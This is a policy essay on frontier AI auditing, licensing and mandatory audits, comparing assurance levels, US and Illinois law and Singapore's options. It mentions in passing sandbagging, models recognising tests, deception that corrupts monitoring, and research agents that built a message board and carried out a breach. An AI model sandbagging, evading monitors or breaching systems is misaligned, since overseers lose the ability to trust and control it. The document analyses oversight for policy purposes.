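*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should check developers' claims against non-public evidence. Its contributors include Adler, Bengio and staff of METR and Apollo Research, though not all of them endorse every claim. The paper warns that an audit can be accurate about the systems it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor may find the main product well controlled and never see a riskier research model. The company may loosen a filter after the audit. Parts that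 are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a thief may be able to copy the weights from a training server even if the public interface is well guarded. The Hugging Face breach fits the first pattern, since it was mostly carried out by a research model.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how the company used its chips could reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews could show who really makes safety decisions and whether staff cut corners. To work out the worst case, auditors would also need versions of the models without safeguards. To protect secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The proposal mainly concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private.

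Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs in the table are their very uncertain estimates. The dates are estimates they made in January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the audit could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with its reasoning visible and safety filters on or off; some company documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company conceals | Now |
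| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
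| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor also reruns some of the company's own tests, checks the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. At level 3, auditors watch major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. Level 4 is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and might be strict enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 "are not yet technically and organizationally feasible".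 They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Level 1, the recommended minimum, would not be enough for the biological weapon claim. It can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, so the third premise would remain largely unchecked. Level 2 goes much further, though the auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving them.

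The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has a narrower view of what outsiders should do. It supports third-party assessment "where appropriate", to complement internal work but not replace it. Assessors can check the developer's tests, apply different methods or supply missing expertise, but the Forum says they should receive only the minimum information necessary. Its report does not cover broader auditing.

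The main disagreement is over who decides how deep an assessment goes. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to engage assessors and how deeply, based on what the developers consider most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, widen the scope when problems emerge, and draw adverse conclusions if a company withholds evidence without good reason. The Forum's caution has some basis, because wider access makes leaks more likely and few organisations can do this work well. But a developer that controls access also controls much of what an assessor can find. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

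### Singapore's scheme and level 1

Singapore's accreditation and output testing resemble level 1 in some respects, though Singapore designed them mainly for companies that use AI rather than frontier developers. The comparison in the table is an inference from the two sets of criteria.

| Criterion | Level 1 audit | Singapore's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A frontier system and the developer's decisions about it | Usually an application built on another company's model |
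| Duration | Typically a few weeks to a few months | The company decides how thoroughly to test |
| Access to the model | Several versions, with reasoning visible and safety filters on or off | The finished application as a black box, plus separate tests of parts such as filters |
| Other information | Overview of safeguards, statements about training, staff interviews | A checklist of the company's own processes; the model developer's test results |
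| Tests | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming | Mostly benchmarks for acceptable answers; red teaming of the application |
| Assessor | A small specialist team that discloses conflicts of interest | The company itself or an outside tester; accreditation checks a tester's skills, finances and track record |
| Conclusion | Whether the auditor found signs of danger or glaring gaps in safeguards | Whether the application met a passing mark that the company chose |

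Singapore comes closest to the researchers' proposals in how it chooses assessors. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements. Singapore already accredits firms for particular testing skills, and could add an endorsement for capability evaluations without changing the programme much.

Access would be harder to arrange. A tester in Singapore cannot turn off the safety filters on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, or compare its unreleased versions, without the developer's consent. The need for consent also affects reports on ordinary applications, because Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic provides for technical exchanges on evaluation, which could grow into level 1 access,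 but only if Anthropic grants it.

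## The case for licensing and mandatory audits

Outside testers elsewhere depend on the same kind of consent. In July 2026, some of them told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, so they reach its request limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

Testers with less time are less likely to find a rare ability. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 200 attempts a day will make 3,000 in 15 days and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In three days they will make only 600 attempts, and the chance falls to 45%.

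Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks testers get short windows and limited access because companies open their private models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Even testers who don't soften their findings might hesitate to ask for another week, or for a version without safety filters, if they expect the company to invite somebody less demanding next time.

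### What a law can compel

A law could make consent unnecessary, but the mildest kind requires only disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, but disclosure gives them no right to test the model.

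A mandatory audit forces a company to submit to an outside check. Illinois's governor signed a law requiring such audits, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit requirement does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model after a bad report.

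Under licensing, a company may not go ahead until an official approves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points when a regulator could step in: before training, before a developer releases the weights, and before it offers access through an interface. Only approval before training would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

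### The argument for approval

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models may need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, misuse is difficult to prevent once many people have access to a model, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards.

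The researchers concluded that governments need a way to set safety standards, enough information to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. They thought voluntary certification might help with compliance but would probably not be enough. They therefore suggested either a supervisory authority that can punish violations or a licence for deploying frontier models, and perhaps for developing them. They were cautious about the design, warning against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

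Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to apply to models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them. A regulator would therefore need another sign of danger, and they suggested starting with a threshold for the computing power used in training. Such a threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some small dangerous ones. They acknowledged that their definition of the models to be regulated was not precise enough for a law.

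Haydn Belfield sets out how regulation could tighten gradually in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, companies would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case like those for nuclear power plants. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run should not go ahead unless regulators could be assured that the risk was low enough.

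Belfield argues that this would add little work, because training runs are expensive and companies already assess the risks while planning them. The argument is convincing for notification and for sharing an existing assessment. Approval could be much more burdensome, since a company might have to redesign the run or leave its chips idle while it waited.

The United States has acquired something like licensing without passing a licensing law, an arrangement Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which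 did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These events show that a government can stop a model within days if it has a suitable legal power. But Anderljung and colleagues wanted many parties to help write the standards, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Developers can hardly prove that they meet a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials are testing for the right dangers.

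### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society should put most of its defences outside the model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. A phishing email, for example, may only tell an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly ordinary questions about synthetic biology.

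This is a stronger argument against tests of refusals, such as the Starter Kit's weapons prompts, than against capability evaluations. Narayanan and Kapoor still want red teaming, led by third parties, as an early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models. A developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may discover a danger it can't prevent, so it is better off not looking. This also supports Chan's complaint, since developers who would rather not know have little reason to give testers more time.

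In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. To guard against hacking, they would help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find and repair security flaws in their systems. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't require anyone to know what a particular model can do.

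The researchers argue that licensing would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They put the gap between the most capable models and those available to everyone at a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps the publication of research, and one discovery that made training cheap could still undo the effort. The researchers ask supporters of such measures to say where the restrictions would stop.

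Events in June give this worry some support. Weeks earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had rated voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild intervention. The government then announced a voluntary framework and forced a company to withdraw two models in the same month. But one of their main objections to extraordinary measures, that such measures bypass normal lawmaking, does not apply to a statute like SB 315. They also count auditing and transparency among the policies that both sides accept. Their dispute with Anderljung and colleagues is therefore mostly about approval.

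How much a few months are worth depends on what defenders can do with them. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they get the model before attackers do, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor see some merit in evaluations before release. A country that does not yet screen DNA orders probably cannot build a reliable screening system that quickly. That is a reason to start building resilience now, but it also makes any delay more valuable in the meantime.

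The argument about context is weaker when nobody is misusing the model. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user. The relevant context was OpenAI's own test environment, including its isolation and monitoring, which an outsider could have checked only by auditing the company. Cullen O'Keefe, who also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in his reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

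Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only partly supports Singapore's focus on applications. They do not discuss AI Verify, but their view supports testing a medical chatbot in medical use, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who relies on it. The argument does not apply to catastrophic misuse. Someone seeking a weapon can choose another application or download a model, so a safe airport chatbot offers no protection. Application tests also cannot check the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for this case, such as screening DNA orders.

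### If a licence rests on the same tests

A regulator that approves models using capability evaluations will miss whatever the evaluations miss. A law cannot create a test for a threat that nobody has imagined, or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. A licence could even do harm if the public took it for an official finding that the model was safe.

Supporters can answer that the law changes what happens when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, a model with a 30% chance of a dangerous capability still had a 23% chance after a clean result on a test that would reveal it only 30% of the time. In a voluntary system, the developer can release the model, since nobody has found anything wrong. A regulator that required the chance to be below 5% would refuse approval until the model passed a test that would reveal the capability about 88% of the time.

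But about 77% of the models that the regulator refused on that evidence would not have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to show that a test is 88% reliable rather than 30%. The regulator would have to rely on expert judgement and would probably face strong pressure to accept optimistic estimates for very valuable models.

The table compares how the three kinds of law could help with particular weaknesses. The entries are inferences from the researchers' arguments and assume well-drafted laws.

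| Weakness of testing | Disclosure | Mandatory audit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time or access | Can reveal how long testers had | Can guarantee a minimum | Regulator can wait until testers finish |
| Weak elicitation | Outsiders can criticise published methods | Auditors can try better methods | Developer must justify its methods |
| Threats nobody has thought of | Incident reports may reveal them afterwards | Little help | Little help |
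| Models that recognise tests | Little help | Auditors can examine reasoning and internals | Unresolved doubt can count against release |
| Harm before release | Incident reports, after the event | Helps if auditors see internal models | Helps if the rule covers training or internal use |

The strongest reason to compel developers is therefore to gain access, which can improve the tests themselves. Shifting the burden of proof also helps, but the worse the tests are, the more harmless models a regulator must hold back to stop a few dangerous ones.

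### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Mandatory audits can also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep audits, worry about a "checkbox exercise" in which auditors confirm that documents exist without asking whether the safeguards work. They also note that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. An annual audit, as in Illinois, may therefore reveal more about a company's procedures than about its newest model. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

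If a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as do testers who depend on a developer's goodwill. Legally requiring audits doesn't remove this incentive, and may create a market for lenient audits. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

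The researchers also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation could do this on a small scale, since the accreditations it grants to testers last only 12 months. To do it well, the Foundation would have to repeat some of the testers' work to check whether they had missed anything.

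### What Singapore could require

Singapore can license businesses that operate on its own territory, though it cannot send inspectors to a training run in California. On October 7, 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires licences for large data centres and cloud providers (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The bill covers about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. Its rules concern security, recovery from disruptions and energy efficiency, not the AI models that run on the machines.

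A Singaporean licence for frontier models would protect the country much less. If Singapore refused a model, criminals abroad could still use it to attack Singaporean targets, and a pathogen made elsewhere could still reach the country. A developer might also prefer to leave a small market. K Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, said that countries "are all now dependent on these major tech companies" and have to work with them (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). He had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others for transparency and early warning of incidents.

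The American order of June 12, which barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, showed how little control Singapore has over its access to such models. When a member of Parliament asked about the order, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access. It added that most users in Singapore do not need frontier models, though they are helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity. Singapore could therefore probably do without an unapproved model for most purposes, but losing it would hurt cybersecurity, where the country also fears attacks.

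A narrower rule looks more practical. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Singapore could do this for its own agencies, and its regulators could ask the same of banks and hospitals. Singapore could start by asking developers for reports from the audits that Illinois will require. A developer that refused would lose the contract.

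Ministers have spoken of stronger rules without committing to any. On September 17, Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She did not propose licences for models, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses the US aviation regulator as one of its examples of approval. On October 2 she said that developers' safeguards were insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to open models, and that safeguards should grow with the potential impact of what an AI system does (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*). Four days later, the government was studying such safeguards (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger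 safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

The ministry's written answers partly explain its hesitation. Asked in February how it would audit models, MDDI said that testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. In July, it told Parliament that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When another member asked in August whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory, MDDI referred him to the July answer. Supporters of licensing instead see immature tests as a reason to make developers prove now that their models are safe, since models will keep advancing while the standards develop.

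Singapore has been bolder abroad. At the United Nations on September 26, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for exploring a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He said it was too late for a pause, but suggested an institution that could set common technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention usually sets out principles and institutions first, so any duty to submit to audits would probably come later. The convention would also achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

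The pilot that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed on October 28 could start sooner. Interested countries would agree on categories of AI incidents and securely exchange information about them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted it to include near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting requirements. Such a system might have alerted other developers to the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, weeks before the breach. Sharing incidents can reveal threats that no tester thought of, but only after something has gone wrong. A voluntary pilot would also again depend on developers to report their own failures.

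Singapore still had no binding rule on frontier models by early November. It relied on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, as Chee (2026) had described in September in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*. On November 4, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government would build on emerging standards and assess whether it might eventually need a national registry of AI agents. Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).
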